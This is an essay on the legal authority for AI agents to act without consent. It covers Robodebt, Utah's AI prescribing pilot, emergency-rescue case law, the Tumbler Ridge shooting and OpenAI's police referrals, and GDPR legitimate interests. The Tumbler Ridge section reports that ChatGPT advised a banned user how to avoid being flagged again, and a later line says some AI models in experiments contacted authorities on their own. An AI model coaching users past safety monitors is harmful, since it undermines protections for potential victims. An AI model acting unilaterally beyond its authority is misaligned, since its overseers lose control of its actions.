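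An AI agent could make this problem harder to detect. Robodebt applied one fixed method, so lawyers could check it before the first letter went out, and some did. An agent told to "recover overpayments" might choose a different method in each case. One solution would be to specify which evidence can establish a debt, such as payslips or employers' payroll records, and have separate software reject any demand that lacks it.

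### Utah's permission and the patient's consent

Utah addressed legal authority before its pilot of AI prescribing began. On October 5, 2026, the startup Nolla Health launched a one-year program in which an AI system prescribes creams and other topical treatments for mild to moderate acne. Practicing medicine in Utah ordinarily requires a state license, according to KSL's *Utah pilot lets artificial intelligence prescribe acne treatments*. But the legislature has created an Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy that can relax a state rule for one AI product for a limited time, if the agency that normally enforces the rule also agrees.

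Utah's *Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy* (2026) cites the statute that authorizes this relief, and it limits the relief to the activities in Nolla's proposal. All other laws still apply. Nolla may not suggest that the state endorses its product, and its terms of service may not exclude liability for medical harm.

Physicians review the AI's work in three stages, which ABC News' *Medical company announces program for 'AI-powered prescriptions' in Utah* (2026) describes:

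| Stage | Patients | Physician review | Minimum length |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | The first 100 | Two physicians independently approve every prescription before it reaches the patient | 4 weeks |
| 2 | Up to 500 | The AI issues prescriptions, and a physician reviews every case afterwards, at least weekly | 8 weeks |
| 3 | Later patients | A physician reviews a 10% sample each month and every case with an escalation or side effect | None stated |

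To advance, Nolla needs 95% agreement with physicians, no serious adverse events and the state's written approval. These are modest requirements. If 100 patients have no serious adverse event, the true rate could still plausibly be as high as 3%. The agreement rate measures whether the AI decides as its reviewers do, and they may make the same mistakes. This evidence is more acceptable for acne creams, which are low-risk, than it would be for heart drugs.

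Utah's earlier pilot, in which an AI from the company Doctronic renews existing prescriptions, suggests that the stages serve a purpose. Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic's AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* reports that Doctronic's physicians, who were still reviewing the AI's work, agreed with 91% of the renewals it recommended in its first five months, although the sample was small.

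The state's agreement permits Nolla to perform a regulated role, but not to treat any particular person. Each patient gives informed consent before she answers a questionnaire and scans her face. The agreement would not be a defense if Nolla treated a competent adult who had refused, and a patient's enthusiasm could not replace the state's permission. Licensing also protects people who cannot judge whether a prescriber is competent.

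Some public mandates override an individual's refusal, as when a court orders a man with infectious tuberculosis to stay in isolation, but Utah's does not. A company would be misleading people if it presented a state's approval as a reason not to ask the patient.

### Broad statutes, unexplained decisions and weak appeals

Legislating in public loses much of its value if the law lets officials decide almost everything later. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy has very broad power because its program, according to its *Frequently Asked Questions*, is open to any AI application that conflicts with a state rule in any regulated field. But the office publishes its agreements, reports to the legislature every year and can extend a 12-month pilot at most twice, so lawmakers can intervene if they dislike the results.

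Outsiders can also object, as Utah's Medical Board did when it raised concerns about how physicians supervised the prescribing pilots. In reply, the Utah Department of Commerce's *Medical Board Doctronic Response* (2026) described the department's mandate as evaluating whether a company can use AI "safely enough to merit temporary regulatory relief". An experimental mandate like this seems reasonable for acne prescriptions, but it would be a poor basis for AI decisions about removing children from their parents, because the harm would be hard to undo and the people affected could not decline to take part.

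Australia still has no general statute on automated government decisions, although the Robodebt Royal Commission recommended one in 2023. In *Safeguards are urgently needed to prevent a Robodebt repeat* (2026), Kate Chaney, an independent member of parliament, criticizes the government for introducing automated tools in aged care and disability support that staff have little power to override. She introduced a bill in September 2026. According to the bill tracker OPAX's summary, *Automated Decision-Making (Safeguards and Transparency) Bill 2026* (2026), it would regulate automation that other laws authorize and would not create a new power to automate. The government has separately asked its attorney-general to develop a framework, as iTnews' *Feds move to regulate automated decision-making* reports.

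Information Age's *'Can you do my tax?'* (2026) reports that Australia's tax and benefits agencies expect people to start using AI agents to deal with them. Only the tax office's own system would exercise the office's powers. An agent that files Joan's tax return acts on her authority, not a public mandate, even though the law obliges her to file.

The EU's AI Act will not supply a missing mandate either. It imposes duties on high-risk systems, including those used to assess eligibility for public benefits. *Regulating AI Agents* (Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt, 2026) notes that lawmakers have delayed these duties until December 2027 or August 2028, depending on the type of system. According to the Act's recitals, classifying a system as high-risk does not make its use lawful under other EU laws.

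A lawful mandate can still produce decisions that nobody can explain. In a 2025 case about credit scoring, *Dun & Bradstreet Austria*, the EU Court of Justice held that people are entitled to an intelligible account of the procedure and principles actually applied to their data, and that handing over a complex formula is not enough. The Royal Commission wanted agencies to explain automated decisions in plain language and open their rules and algorithms to independent experts. Such disclosure would have exposed Robodebt's division by 26. It would be less useful for a language model, which may have no written rule and may produce a plausible but inaccurate explanation of how it reached a result. An agency could reduce the problem by calculating the debt with a published formula and using the model only to find documents.

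Appeals can also fail to stop a practice even when people win them. Beach records that a tribunal rejected income averaging in numerous decisions while the government continued to use it. A successful appeal could cancel one person's debt without stopping debt letters to others. The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme recommended publishing significant first-level rulings and bringing them to senior officials' attention. It also recommended that agencies not pursue a debt while a person is disputing it, unless a law expressly allows them to.

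Officials could go further and suspend an automated method for everyone once a tribunal has found it unlawful, at least until a higher court decides. Utah's pilot programs have a similar safety rule. According to the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, a critical system failure or severe adverse event halts the AI's independent prescribing, and physicians resume reviewing every case.

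## The case for emergency authority

Emergency authority is permission to act without consent to prevent serious harm when there is no time to ask. A passer-by may drag a man out of the path of a bus, and a surgeon may operate on an unconscious driver. People have always helped strangers in danger without a statute or an agreement, whereas a public mandate depends on a law passed in advance.

An agent asks for consent so that people can control their own affairs. Joan can't exercise that control while she is unconscious on her floor, so waiting for her permission does not serve her autonomy. If she dies while the agent waits, she also loses every later choice.

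Hypothetical consent often supports the same conclusion as emergency authority, but it requires evidence of what the particular person would want, and a surgeon has none about a driver she has never met. Emergency authority lets her presume that the driver wants to live unless she has reason to think otherwise.

### Five conditions

Legal systems define emergency authority in different ways, but most versions have roughly these conditions:

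- **Serious and imminent harm.** Someone is likely to die or suffer grave injury unless another person acts soon. Some doctrines also cover property.
- **No time for consent.** Nobody can reach the person, or anyone entitled to decide for her, before the harm occurs.
- **A necessary and proportionate step.** The action is likely to help, and nothing less intrusive would do.
- **No known refusal.** The rescuer has no good reason to believe that she has competently refused this kind of help.
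- **Prompt handover and disclosure.** The rescuer returns control to her, or passes it to professionals, as soon as possible and tells her what he did.

Under these conditions, the agent may not pay the electricity bill or block the suspicious transfer without asking Joan, because it can reach her about both. A relative who has been draining her savings for months is doing serious harm, but the agent usually has time to speak to Joan before reporting him.

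The Canadian case *Murray v. McMurchy* (1949) illustrates the difference between a necessary step and a convenient one. During a Caesarean section, a doctor found tumors in the patient's uterus that could make another pregnancy dangerous, so he tied her fallopian tubes. The court held him liable because the danger was not immediate and he could have waited for her to wake up and decide.

### Medical necessity and the right to refuse

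*In re F* (1989) is the leading English case on treatment without consent. F was a 36-year-old woman with a severe mental disability who lived in a hospital and had begun a sexual relationship. Her doctors wanted to sterilize her. She could not understand the operation, and at the time nobody in England, not even a judge, could consent for an adult. The House of Lords held that doctors could lawfully treat a patient who could not consent if the treatment was in her best interests.

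Lord Goff required that there be a need to act when it is not practicable to communicate with the person being assisted, and that the action be one a reasonable person would take in the assisted person's best interests. He added that a rescuer may not step in when someone more appropriate is available and willing to act, or when it would go against the known wishes of an assisted person who can form them rationally.

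F's operation was not an emergency, however. Her doctors had months to plan it, and Lord Goff reasoned that the test was necessity rather than urgency. That reasoning allows people with lasting disabilities to receive routine care such as dental work and vaccinations, but it also extends a principle for accidents to an irreversible operation. Unless the danger must be imminent, necessity lets whoever is in charge of a person decide what is best for her. The Mental Capacity Act has since replaced most of this doctrine in England and Wales with statutory rules. A deployer that cited *In re F* for anything less than an emergency would be claiming a guardian's power without having been appointed as one.

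*Malette v. Shulman* (1990) shows that a patient's refusal overrides a doctor's power to treat in an emergency. Georgette Malette arrived at an Ontario hospital unconscious and badly hurt after a car accident. A nurse found a signed but undated card in her purse that identified her as a Jehovah's Witness and asked that she not be given blood under any circumstances. Dr. Shulman believed she would die without a transfusion and gave her one. She recovered well, sued him for battery and won C$20,000, and the Ontario Court of Appeal upheld the award.

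Shulman argued that Malette might have changed her religion since signing the card, or might have signed it without understanding that she could die. The court ruled that a doctor cannot set aside an apparently valid refusal because of such speculation. The ruling was hard on a doctor who had probably saved her life, but without it a refusal would count only while the patient was awake to repeat it. An AI agent that has read years of Joan's mail is likely to know more about her wishes than an emergency room doctor who has never met her, so it has less excuse for overlooking a refusal.

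### Acting for an absent owner

Agency law has a version of this doctrine called agency of necessity. In *Great Northern Railway v. Swaffield* (1874), a horse arrived at a station late at night and nobody came to collect it. The railway had nowhere to keep the horse, so it paid a stable and later recovered the cost from the owner.

*Springer v. Great Western Railway* (1921) had the opposite outcome. Bad weather and a strike delayed a shipment of tomatoes, which began to rot, and the railway sold them locally. It had to compensate the owner because it could have contacted him first. A quick sale may well have been best, but the decision was the owner's as long as the railway could reach him.

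Civil-law countries have a broader doctrine called *negotiorum gestio*, or benevolent intervention in another's affairs. A neighbor who has a burst pipe repaired while the homeowner is abroad can claim his expenses. Under the German Civil Code, he must act in the owner's interest and in line with her actual or presumed wishes. He must also notify her as soon as he can and await her decision unless waiting would be dangerous. French law requires him to continue until the owner can take over. The *Draft Common Frame of Reference*, a model code by European scholars, denies protection to someone who had a reasonable chance to find out the owner's wishes but didn't do so.

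These property cases suggest that emergency authority can extend beyond threats to life. If a pipe burst while Joan was on a flight, her agent could probably call a plumber. But phones have made owners much easier to reach than in 1874, so agency of necessity now rarely applies.

### Vital interests in the GDPR

The GDPR's vital-interests basis covers only what is essential to someone's life, for example in an epidemic or a natural disaster. The recitals advise that when an organization processes one person's data to protect another, it should generally use this basis only if no other is clearly available.

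The rule for health data is stricter. Article 9 allows an organization to use such data to protect vital interests only if the person is physically or legally incapable of consenting. A report that Joan has fallen and does not respond is health data, and the exception applies because she can't answer. It wouldn't apply if she were awake and telling the agent not to call.

The vital-interests basis is also a poor fit for monitoring. Sharing Joan's address with an ambulance service at 3 a.m. responds to an emergency, but the sensors also record her movements on nights when nothing happens. The deployer could have asked for her explicit consent to that recording when she installed the sensors.

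### Protecting other people from the user

The ambulance call is for Joan's own benefit, so she can refuse it. If a user tells an agent that he plans to kill his brother, his refusal to let the agent warn anyone doesn't matter in the same way, because he has no right to decide whether his brother is safe. The agent may warn the brother or the police because the brother has a claim not to be attacked.

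That removes one condition but makes the others more important. A mistaken rescuer usually causes embarrassment and expense for the person he meant to help, whereas a mistaken report can bring armed police to an innocent person's door. In a rescue, imminence explains why nobody could ask the person first. When the threat is to others, asking the suspect for permission would be pointless, but requiring imminence helps distinguish a plan from a fantasy and leaves time for slower, more accurate procedures when the danger is remote.

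*Tarasoff v. Regents of the University of California* (1976) is the best-known decision on such threats, and *Tarasoff Meets the AI Age* (Lior, 2026) applies it to AI companies. Prosenjit Poddar, an outpatient at a university hospital, told his therapists that he intended to kill Tatiana Tarasoff. They notified the campus police, who questioned him, found him rational and let him go after he promised to stay away from her. Nobody warned her, and he killed her. The California Supreme Court held that a therapist who determines, or should determine, that a patient poses a serious danger to an identifiable person must use reasonable care to protect that person.

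*Tarasoff* imposes a duty to act. Where the law only permits disclosure, a therapist may break a confidence without being liable to the patient, but where it requires disclosure, the victim's family may sue her if she stays silent. Lior counts 29 American states that impose a duty to warn or protect, 17 that only permit therapists to do so, and four that have neither rule.

The same difference applies to rescue. Common law generally lets a stranger save a drowning man but doesn't require it, while German law makes it a crime to withhold help one could reasonably give in an accident.

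American communications law also makes an exception for emergencies. The Stored Communications Act of 1986 generally forbids companies that provide communication or computer-storage services to the public from disclosing the contents of users' messages. But a provider may, though it doesn't have to, disclose them to a government body if the provider believes in good faith that an emergency involving danger of death or serious physical injury requires disclosure without delay. This exception does not cover disclosure to relatives or a threatened person.

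It isn't clear whether the Act covers chatbots. On December 3, 2026, a federal judge found that OpenAI had not shown that the Act applies to ChatGPT, according to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Moves to Dismiss Tumbler Ridge Lawsuits* (2026). If it does not apply, a chatbot company doesn't need the Act's emergency exception, though privacy law and the company's promises may still restrict disclosure.

Article 18 of the EU's Digital Services Act requires a hosting service to tell the authorities promptly when it becomes aware of information suggesting a crime that threatens someone's life or safety. Lawyers disagree about whether a private conversation with a chatbot counts as hosting.

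### The Tumbler Ridge shooting

The most important dispute about an AI company's duty to report a threat concerns a school shooting in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia. In June 2025, OpenAI's automated systems flagged a local teenager's ChatGPT account. *New lawsuits claim OpenAI execs put image ahead of safety* (Bond, 2026) reports that one lawsuit gives the label as "gun violence activity and planning". Staff reviewed the account, and OpenAI shut it down but did not contact the police.

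On February 10, 2026, the user, then 18, killed her mother and half-brother at home, five students and a teacher at the school, and then herself. About two dozen others were injured. In a letter to Canada's AI minister that month, O'Leary (2026), OpenAI's vice president of global policy, wrote that in 2025 the company had not found "credible and imminent planning" that met its threshold for a referral. O'Leary added that the company had since loosened its criteria and would refer the same account if it were discovered now.

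The letter also disclosed that the user had opened a second account, which OpenAI found only after the police released her name. A *Mother Jones* journalist who reviewed large parts of both accounts reported that ChatGPT had advised the user on how to avoid being flagged again. OpenAI had not told the journalist whether its systems ever flagged the second account, according to *Ottawa says Tumbler Ridge ChatGPT report raises ‘serious questions’ about OpenAI* (Vennavally-Rao, 2026).

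Seven families sued OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, in April 2026. Thirty more suits followed on September 2, and the province and the local school board sued on September 21. By November there were 41. Sharma (2026), in *B.C. sues OpenAI*, lists the province's claims, which include the following. All are allegations that no court has tested:

- OpenAI's reviewers identified a credible risk and recommended telling the police, but its leaders declined.
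- OpenAI again supplied ChatGPT to someone it had banned for violent misuse, and so aided the shooting.
- OpenAI publicly undertook to detect and refer threats, and then did so carelessly.

The September plaintiffs also allege that OpenAI's public relations team overruled its safety staff. OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, told NPR that this was false and that public relations considerations played no part.

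OpenAI mainly argues that it had no duty to warn. California's rule applies to psychotherapists, and OpenAI's lawyers argue that neither the company nor ChatGPT is a licensed psychotherapist (McIntyre, 2026, *OpenAI asks judge to throw out Tumbler Ridge shooting lawsuits*). They also argue that the First Amendment protects conversations with chatbots, as it does books and video games, and that British Columbia is the more appropriate place for a trial. In a later filing, OpenAI said ChatGPT had refused the user's prompts more than 1,800 times and recommended professional help more than 500 times. Mark Stacey, whose wife was killed at the school, replies that ChatGPT acted much like a therapist for some users, including this one.

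The argument about licenses is strong when applied to the California statute that codified *Tarasoff*, but weaker against the original reasoning. In 1976 the judges created the duty because therapists had special knowledge of a danger and a special relationship with the person who posed it. A later court could extend the duty to other relationships. Lior favors a narrow duty for AI companies and considers Tumbler Ridge a relatively straightforward case because software flagged the account and people reviewed it. She also warns that a broad duty could encourage companies to stop monitoring to avoid learning anything they would have to report.

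A duty that begins when a trained reviewer concludes that a threat is credible seems more defensible than a duty to predict violence. The plaintiffs would still need to prove that a report would have made a difference, and in *Tarasoff* the police released the man despite having a report.

OpenAI's policy already provided for referrals to the police, and the company did not claim that it had lacked permission, so the dispute is hardly about whether it was allowed to make one. Under a strict reading of the five conditions, however, its authority was doubtful, because the shooting was eight months away and reviewers had seen no imminent plan. This suggests that imminence should not be an absolute requirement when someone credibly threatens others. Otherwise, the company must wait for a clearer warning that may never appear, because a banned user can continue elsewhere.

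No Canadian law sets out when AI companies must report. Giansante points out in *The Tumbler Ridge Shooting and Canada's AI Accountability Gap* that banks are legally required to report suspected money laundering, while AI companies choose their own reporting thresholds. British Columbia's government (2026) has asked for national thresholds. In March 2026, the federal AI minister asked OpenAI to reassess every message it had flagged over the past year for possible referral (Osman, 2026, *Ottawa demands OpenAI revisit ChatGPT messages flagged for safety reasons*). A search through a year of old conversations is hard to describe as an emergency measure and would be better based on a statute.

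### OpenAI's referral process

OpenAI's *Our commitment to community safety* (2026) describes how a conversation can lead to a police report:

1. Automated tools, including classifiers and reasoning models, look for signs of violence or other policy violations.
2. Trained reviewers read flagged conversations in context. They can dismiss a case, ban the user or escalate it.
3. Investigators assess the escalated cases against structured criteria, with help from mental-health and behavioral experts in difficult ones.
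4. If they find an "imminent and credible" risk of harm to others, OpenAI notifies law enforcement.

A case can now qualify without the user mentioning a target, means and time. People make the decision in this process, whereas in some experiments AI models have contacted authorities on their own.

OpenAI may also notify parents who have linked their account to a teenager's if its software and reviewers detect possible acute distress, though the parents can't read the conversations. Since July 2026, they have also received an alert if the company deactivates the teenager's account over violence, according to Constantin's *ChatGPT teen safety* (2026). OpenAI's *An update on our mental health-related work* (2026) announced a trusted-contact feature that lets adult users name someone to be notified if they may need support.

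The trusted-contact alert rests on consent, because the user chooses the contact beforehand. A parental alert relies partly on a parent's authority over a child. Only the police referral really needs emergency authority.

OpenAI made more than 200 such referrals from July to September 2026, according to an October post quoted in *OpenAI made over 200 law enforcement referrals in Q3 2026* (Rijo, 2026). Far fewer emergency disclosures begin with a request from the authorities. OpenAI received 28 emergency requests from governments in the first half of 2026, according to its *Trust & transparency* page. In the second half of 2025, it received ten and disclosed data in response to one, according to a company report.

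OpenAI says the referrals help disrupt violent plots, but it has not published how many led to charges or turned out to be mistaken. It cites the case of a Brazilian farmer accused of discussing plans to kill his eight-year-old son and attack police officers. OpenAI told the FBI, which passed the information to Brazil. The man spent 54 days in custody before he was released with an electronic bracelet and ordered to stay away from his son. He denies guilt, and his lawyer objects that OpenAI supplied only his side of the conversation. The referral may have saved a child's life or led to the detention of an innocent man, and the number of referrals doesn't show how often each happens.

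### How rare threats produce false alarms

Accurate software can still accuse many harmless people, as a calculation with invented figures shows. Suppose a chatbot has 500 million users, of whom 500 are planning serious violence, and software flags 99% of the dangerous users (its sensitivity) and correctly ignores 99.9% of the others (its specificity).

The software flags 99% of the 500 dangerous users, or 495 people, and misses five. It also flags 0.1% of the 499,999,500 harmless users, or about 500,000 people. Because harmless users outnumber dangerous ones by about a million to one, only about one alarm in a thousand is genuine, even though the software is right about nearly everyone.

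Now suppose human reviewers confirm 90% of the genuine alarms and dismiss 99% of the false ones. The company could also raise the software's threshold so that it flags only 70% of the dangerous users but just 0.01% of the harmless ones.

| Procedure | Dangerous users reported | Dangerous users missed | Harmless users reported | Share of reports that are right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Software alone | 495 | 5 | 500,000 | 0.1% |
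| Software, then human review | 446 | 54 | 5,000 | 8% |
| Higher threshold, then human review | 315 | 185 | 500 | 39% |

Human review removes most of the false alarms, but spending ten minutes on each case would take reviewers about 83,000 hours. The higher threshold cuts their work by roughly nine-tenths and makes each report far more reliable, but it misses 131 more dangerous users. The table probably overstates the reviewers' accuracy, because they would read the same ambiguous text that misled the software and make some of the same mistakes.

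OpenAI's actual referral figures suggest a very selective process. More than 900 million people used ChatGPT each week in February 2026, so 200 referrals in a quarter is about one for every 4.5 million weekly users. But a low referral rate doesn't show that the company refers the right people, and it has not published the error rates needed to check.

No threshold avoids both kinds of error. A company can reduce both at once only with better evidence, which it has few ways to get because a chatbot can't settle whether a threat is real by asking the person who made it. The police can make inquiries that a company can't, which is a reason to refer some uncertain cases to them and to include the user's exact words and the chatbot's replies along with the company's conclusion.

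### The ambulance call

Joan's fall is much easier to judge, because the agent can check the alarm by asking her. When the sensors register a fall at 3 a.m., the agent can speak through a loudspeaker and ring her phone. If she answers that she only dropped a lamp, the alarm was false and the agent doesn't have to tell anyone else. If she says nothing for a minute or two, that is further evidence that something is wrong.

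The harm is serious enough, because an 81-year-old who lies on the floor for hours can suffer hypothermia or kidney damage even if she has broken nothing. Lord Goff's test requires the agent to consider whether someone else is more appropriate to help. Joan's daughter might be, but only if she answers and can arrive quickly, so the agent could call her and the ambulance service at the same time. If Joan was only asleep without her hearing aids, she has had a fright and a crew has made a wasted journey, but that is much less serious than leaving her on the floor if she had fallen.

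The agent should give the dispatcher only what the crew needs, such as Joan's address, her age, the time of the fall and any medical conditions that affect treatment. The crew doesn't need to know about the man she met online. The crew takes over when it arrives, and the agent should later tell Joan whom it called and what it disclosed. If she wakes before the crew arrives and says she is fine, the case for acting without her consent becomes much weaker. But a blow to the head can leave a person confused, so the agent should put her through to the dispatcher rather than cancel the ambulance itself.

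Only a clear refusal would prevent the agent from calling an ambulance. If Joan has told her family that she never wants to go back to a hospital, her refusal is weaker than Malette's card, because paramedics can help her off the floor without taking her anywhere. The agent should tell the paramedics about her wish. If she wrote, while competent and aware of the risk, "Do not call an ambulance if I fall", the agent has no emergency authority to call one.

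A deployer that connects its agent to fall sensors knows that some users will fall, so it can ask each user during setup whom to call and when, instead of guessing later. The railway in *Springer* lost because it had failed to ask an owner it could have reached, and a deployer that had months to ask Joan would be in a similar position. Her answer would settle whether she consented to the ambulance call, and emergency authority would be needed only for dangers that neither she nor the deployer foresaw.

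## The case for weighing legitimate interests

Joan's agent reads her mail every day, and much of it comes from friends who have never dealt with the agent or the company that deploys it. The company's only possible basis under the GDPR for processing these messages is legitimate interests, which requires weighing the purpose of the processing against the friends' own interests. The friends have not consented and have no contract with the company, no statute requires it to read their mail, and a message about a family quarrel is not an emergency.

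Joan needs no lawful basis to read her own mail, because the GDPR exempts purely personal and household activities. That exemption does not cover companies that provide the means for such activities, so the deployer needs a lawful basis.

### Why weighing can be better than asking

People constantly use information about one another without permission. When Joan's eyes are tired, her daughter may read a friend's letter aloud to her, and nobody thinks the daughter should have asked the friend first. If the agent needed every correspondent's agreement, any of them could veto how Joan gets help with her own mail, and a friend who never answers email could block it unintentionally. Asking forty friends for permission would also bother them more than having the agent sort Joan's inbox does.

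Weighing interests can protect the friends better than asking for their consent. Many people agree to things without reading them, and a company that has their agreement does not have to show that its purpose outweighs the intrusion. A company that relies on legitimate interests must show this, even for people who will never complain. It must also judge each use separately, so it may be allowed to use a message for one purpose but not another. If it writes down its reasoning beforehand, others can check it.

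### The three steps, applied to a lunch and a profile

The European Data Protection Board's *Opinion 28/2024 on certain data protection aspects* (2024), requested by Ireland's regulator, explains how the legitimate interests test applies to the development and use of AI models. An organization has to identify a legitimate interest, show that processing personal data is necessary for it, and show that the interests and rights of the people affected do not override it.

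Suppose Joan asks the agent to arrange a lunch with three friends. One of them, Ruth, has written to Joan about a biopsy. The deployer also wants to use the same messages to build a profile of each friend's age, tastes, health and spending habits, and to sell advertising based on it.

An interest is legitimate if it is lawful, clearly stated and real rather than speculative. The lunch easily meets this test because Joan wants to see her friends, and the deployer may rely on her interest as well as its own. The profiles might meet it too, since the EU Court of Justice accepted in 2024 that a commercial interest can be legitimate, in a case about a Dutch tennis federation that passed members' details to sponsors for payment. But "improving our services" would probably be too vague, and keeping data because it might be useful someday serves no present interest.

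Processing is necessary if it achieves the purpose and no less intrusive method would. To find a date, the agent needs recent messages in which the three friends mention when they are free. It can search for these by sender and date, so it does not need Ruth's letters from 2019. The deployer could sell advertising without profiling her, for example by matching advertisements to the page she is viewing.

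The tennis case also limits the argument that asking is impractical. The Court pointed out that the federation could have asked its members before passing on their details. A deployer can likewise ask its own users, but it has no relationship with Ruth. It could write to her only by taking her address from Joan's inbox, which would itself mean using Ruth's data without her consent.

The balance depends on how sensitive the data are, how much the organization collects, whether it combines them with other data, and what may happen to the people concerned. Their reasonable expectations and any benefits to them also count. The EDPB considers these expectations especially important for AI because people find it hard to foresee what a model may do with their data.

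Ruth would hardly be surprised to learn that Joan used software to compare dates for their lunch, and she benefits from the arrangement too. She would be surprised to learn that the deployer had built a profile of her. She has never seen its privacy policy, and in the EDPB's view, mentioning a use there would not be enough to make even a customer expect it. If she writes to six people who all have the same assistant, the deployer could combine what she told each of them and know more about her than any of the six does. Using her data to arrange the lunch should therefore pass the test, but using it to build profiles should not.

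In closer cases, a deployer can add safeguards to tip the balance, but the EDPB warns against counting measures that the GDPR already requires. Deleting Ruth's messages from the agent's memory after the lunch is probably already required. An unconditional opt-out for anyone who writes to a user would go beyond what the GDPR requires.

### Health data in an ordinary inbox

Even for the lunch, legitimate interests may not be enough. Ruth may write, "I can do Thursday, but not Tuesday because of my biopsy." That is health data, for which Article 9 requires a further justification.

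The EU Court of Justice interpreted Article 9's ban on using sensitive data strictly in its 2023 Meta judgment. It held that if a company collects sensitive and other data together and cannot separate them at the time, a single sensitive item brings the whole set under the ban. Applied literally to email, this would prevent companies from processing almost anyone's inbox. The judges were considering tracking by Facebook and may not have intended that result, but no exception in Article 9 clearly covers a mail assistant that comes across another person's biopsy results in the user's email.

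### The Cologne decision on Meta's AI training

A German court took a more permissive view in 2025. Meta had announced that it would rely on legitimate interests to train AI models on the public posts of adult Facebook and Instagram users in the EU. A consumer organization in North Rhine-Westphalia asked the Higher Regional Court of Cologne to block the training. The court refused on May 23, four days before the training was due to start.

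The judges accepted training as a legitimate interest and saw no equally effective alternative to using the posts. In balancing the interests, they gave weight to the posts already being public, to Meta's removal of identifiers such as email addresses and phone numbers, and to users' ability to object or make their posts private. They accepted that people who had posted years earlier could not have expected this use. They thought the Article 9 ban would apply to sensitive information that posts contained about other people only once the person concerned asked Meta to remove it.

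The ruling came in preliminary proceedings, and it only weakly supports training on private mail. Ruth did not publish her letter, and the deployer has not told her about the training or given her a form to object. Two years earlier, the EU Court of Justice had doubted that "product improvement" could justify Meta's large-scale processing of users' data, partly because users could not reasonably expect it.

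### The Digital Omnibus proposal

In its Digital Omnibus package of November 2025, the European Commission proposed to settle part of this dispute by adding an article to the GDPR that would recognize developing and operating AI as a potential legitimate interest. The think tank CERRE's *Making Data Protection Fit for the Age of AI* (2026) welcomes this because legal uncertainty has held back AI development in Europe.

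The EU's data-protection authorities supported the article in February 2026 on condition that it included safeguards, but the member states rejected it in their April draft, according to Agence Europe (2026). Ireland, which was leading the negotiations by the autumn, brought it back as Article 88bis, and the member states included it in their October negotiating position. Germany, Austria and Estonia voted against that position (Rudl, 2026, *Mehr KI-Training, weniger Datenschutz*). The article cannot become law until the European Parliament has settled its own position, and the camps there were far apart in October, according to *EU-Staaten entscheiden über Cookie-Banner, KI-Training und Co* (Ströbele Romero, 2026).

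Critics and supporters disagree about whether the balancing test would survive. *AI* (2026), a statement from the privacy group noyb, argues that the new article automatically assumes that an AI company's interest prevails, even over people who were never its customers. KIberblick argues that the test would remain, because the article refers to the existing basis in Article 6, which includes it. This seems the more natural reading, though courts might still take the explicit mention of AI as a hint about which side should usually prevail.

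The group's complaint about safeguards is harder to answer. The Commission's version included an unconditional right to object, according to Digital Watch's *Proposed GDPR changes target AI development*. The member states' version refers to the ordinary right in Article 21, which would apply anyway and which an organization can sometimes override.

The member states also want a narrow exception for sensitive data. According to KIberblick, it would cover such data only when they are in a training set incidentally. A company that finds them would have to delete them or, if that is technically impossible, keep them out of the model's outputs and away from third parties. This would help a company whose training data happen to include Ruth's biopsy, but it is less clear that it would help an agent that reads letters like hers every day.

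### The UK's recognized legitimate interests

The UK has removed the balancing step for some purposes. Under the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025, an organization no longer has to weigh its interest against the affected person's if the processing is necessary for one of these "recognized legitimate interests":

- giving data to a body that requests them for a public task with a basis in law
- national security, public security or defense
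- responding to an emergency, as defined in civil-contingencies law
- detecting, investigating or preventing crime
- safeguarding children and adults at risk

The rules took effect in February 2026. They are based on the view that Parliament has already done the weighing, and that a charity worker who suspects abuse shouldn't hesitate over a balancing exercise. People keep the right to object. The Act lists direct marketing and network security only as examples of interests that may be legitimate, so organizations still have to do the weighing themselves in those cases.

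If Joan lived in England, the crime purpose might cover a report that a relative was draining her savings. The safeguarding purpose is less certain, because it requires reasonable cause to suspect that an adult has care needs and cannot protect herself as a result. Being 81 is not enough to meet that test. The deployer would also have to show that the report was necessary. The list does not include the lunch or the profiles.

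A fixed list of purposes is quick to apply and gives the organization no chance to exaggerate its own interest. But once the organization can call the processing necessary, a weak suspicion counts as much as a well-founded one. Ministers can also add purposes to the list with Parliament's approval, so the protection depends on their restraint.

### The UK regulator on AI agents

In January 2026, the UK's Information Commissioner's Office (ICO) published its early thinking on AI agents. The law blog Inside Privacy points out that the paper is neither guidance nor a statement of formal expectations, but the paper's chapter *Data protection and privacy risks* deals directly with problems that Joan's agent would raise.

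One problem is that companies may define an agent's purpose so broadly that it covers anything the agent might do. "Helping Joan with everyday life" could cover the lunch and, if read loosely, the profiles as well. The ICO wants a specific purpose for each stage of processing, because without one nobody can tell which data are necessary.

The companies and experts the ICO consulted disagreed about how much data an agent should have. Some wanted users to choose beforehand which information and systems the agent may use for a given purpose. Others favored wider access because context helps an agent learn and personalize its work. The ICO accepts that too little access would limit what agents can do, but it tells organizations not to grant access just because the information might be useful later.

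An agent can infer sensitive data even when it is not looking for them, and this is a problem. It might notice that Ruth is never free on alternate Wednesdays, has stopped drinking wine and prefers restaurants near the hospital, and infer that she is having cancer treatment she has told nobody about. The ICO says organizations should assess beforehand whether an agent could draw such inferences. If it could, they must either have an Article 9 condition and tell people this might happen, or restrict the agent technically.

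In *UK Regulator to Agentic AI Developers and Deployers*, Kerr-Shaw, Ridgway and colleagues at the law firm Skadden give the similar example of a scheduling agent that comes across medical appointments. They find no clear answer in the ICO's paper about how to design such an agent to meet the consent requirements. Explicit consent is hard to obtain even from users, and Ruth is not one, so the technical restriction is the only realistic option for her.

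### A company judging its own case

The main objection to relying on legitimate interests is that the deployer decides whether its own interests outweigh Ruth's. It profits if it decides that they do, and Ruth isn't there to argue against it.

Defenders reply that the deployer has to write its assessment before it starts, which makes it harder to invent reasons later. The EDPB encourages regulators to check whether a company has published its balancing test and involved its data-protection officer. These checks are useful, but a company can still write a careful assessment to justify a decision it has already made. Publishing the assessment matters more than its length, because a privacy group can then point out what the company left out.

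Ruth can also object, as people can under the public-task basis, by giving reasons that relate to her own situation. The company must then justify continuing. But Ruth can't object to something she doesn't know about, and the ICO warns of "invisible processing" that prevents people from using their rights. The deployer could easily reduce this problem by having the agent add a line when it writes to Ruth about the lunch, saying that software reads Joan's mail, with a link for objecting.

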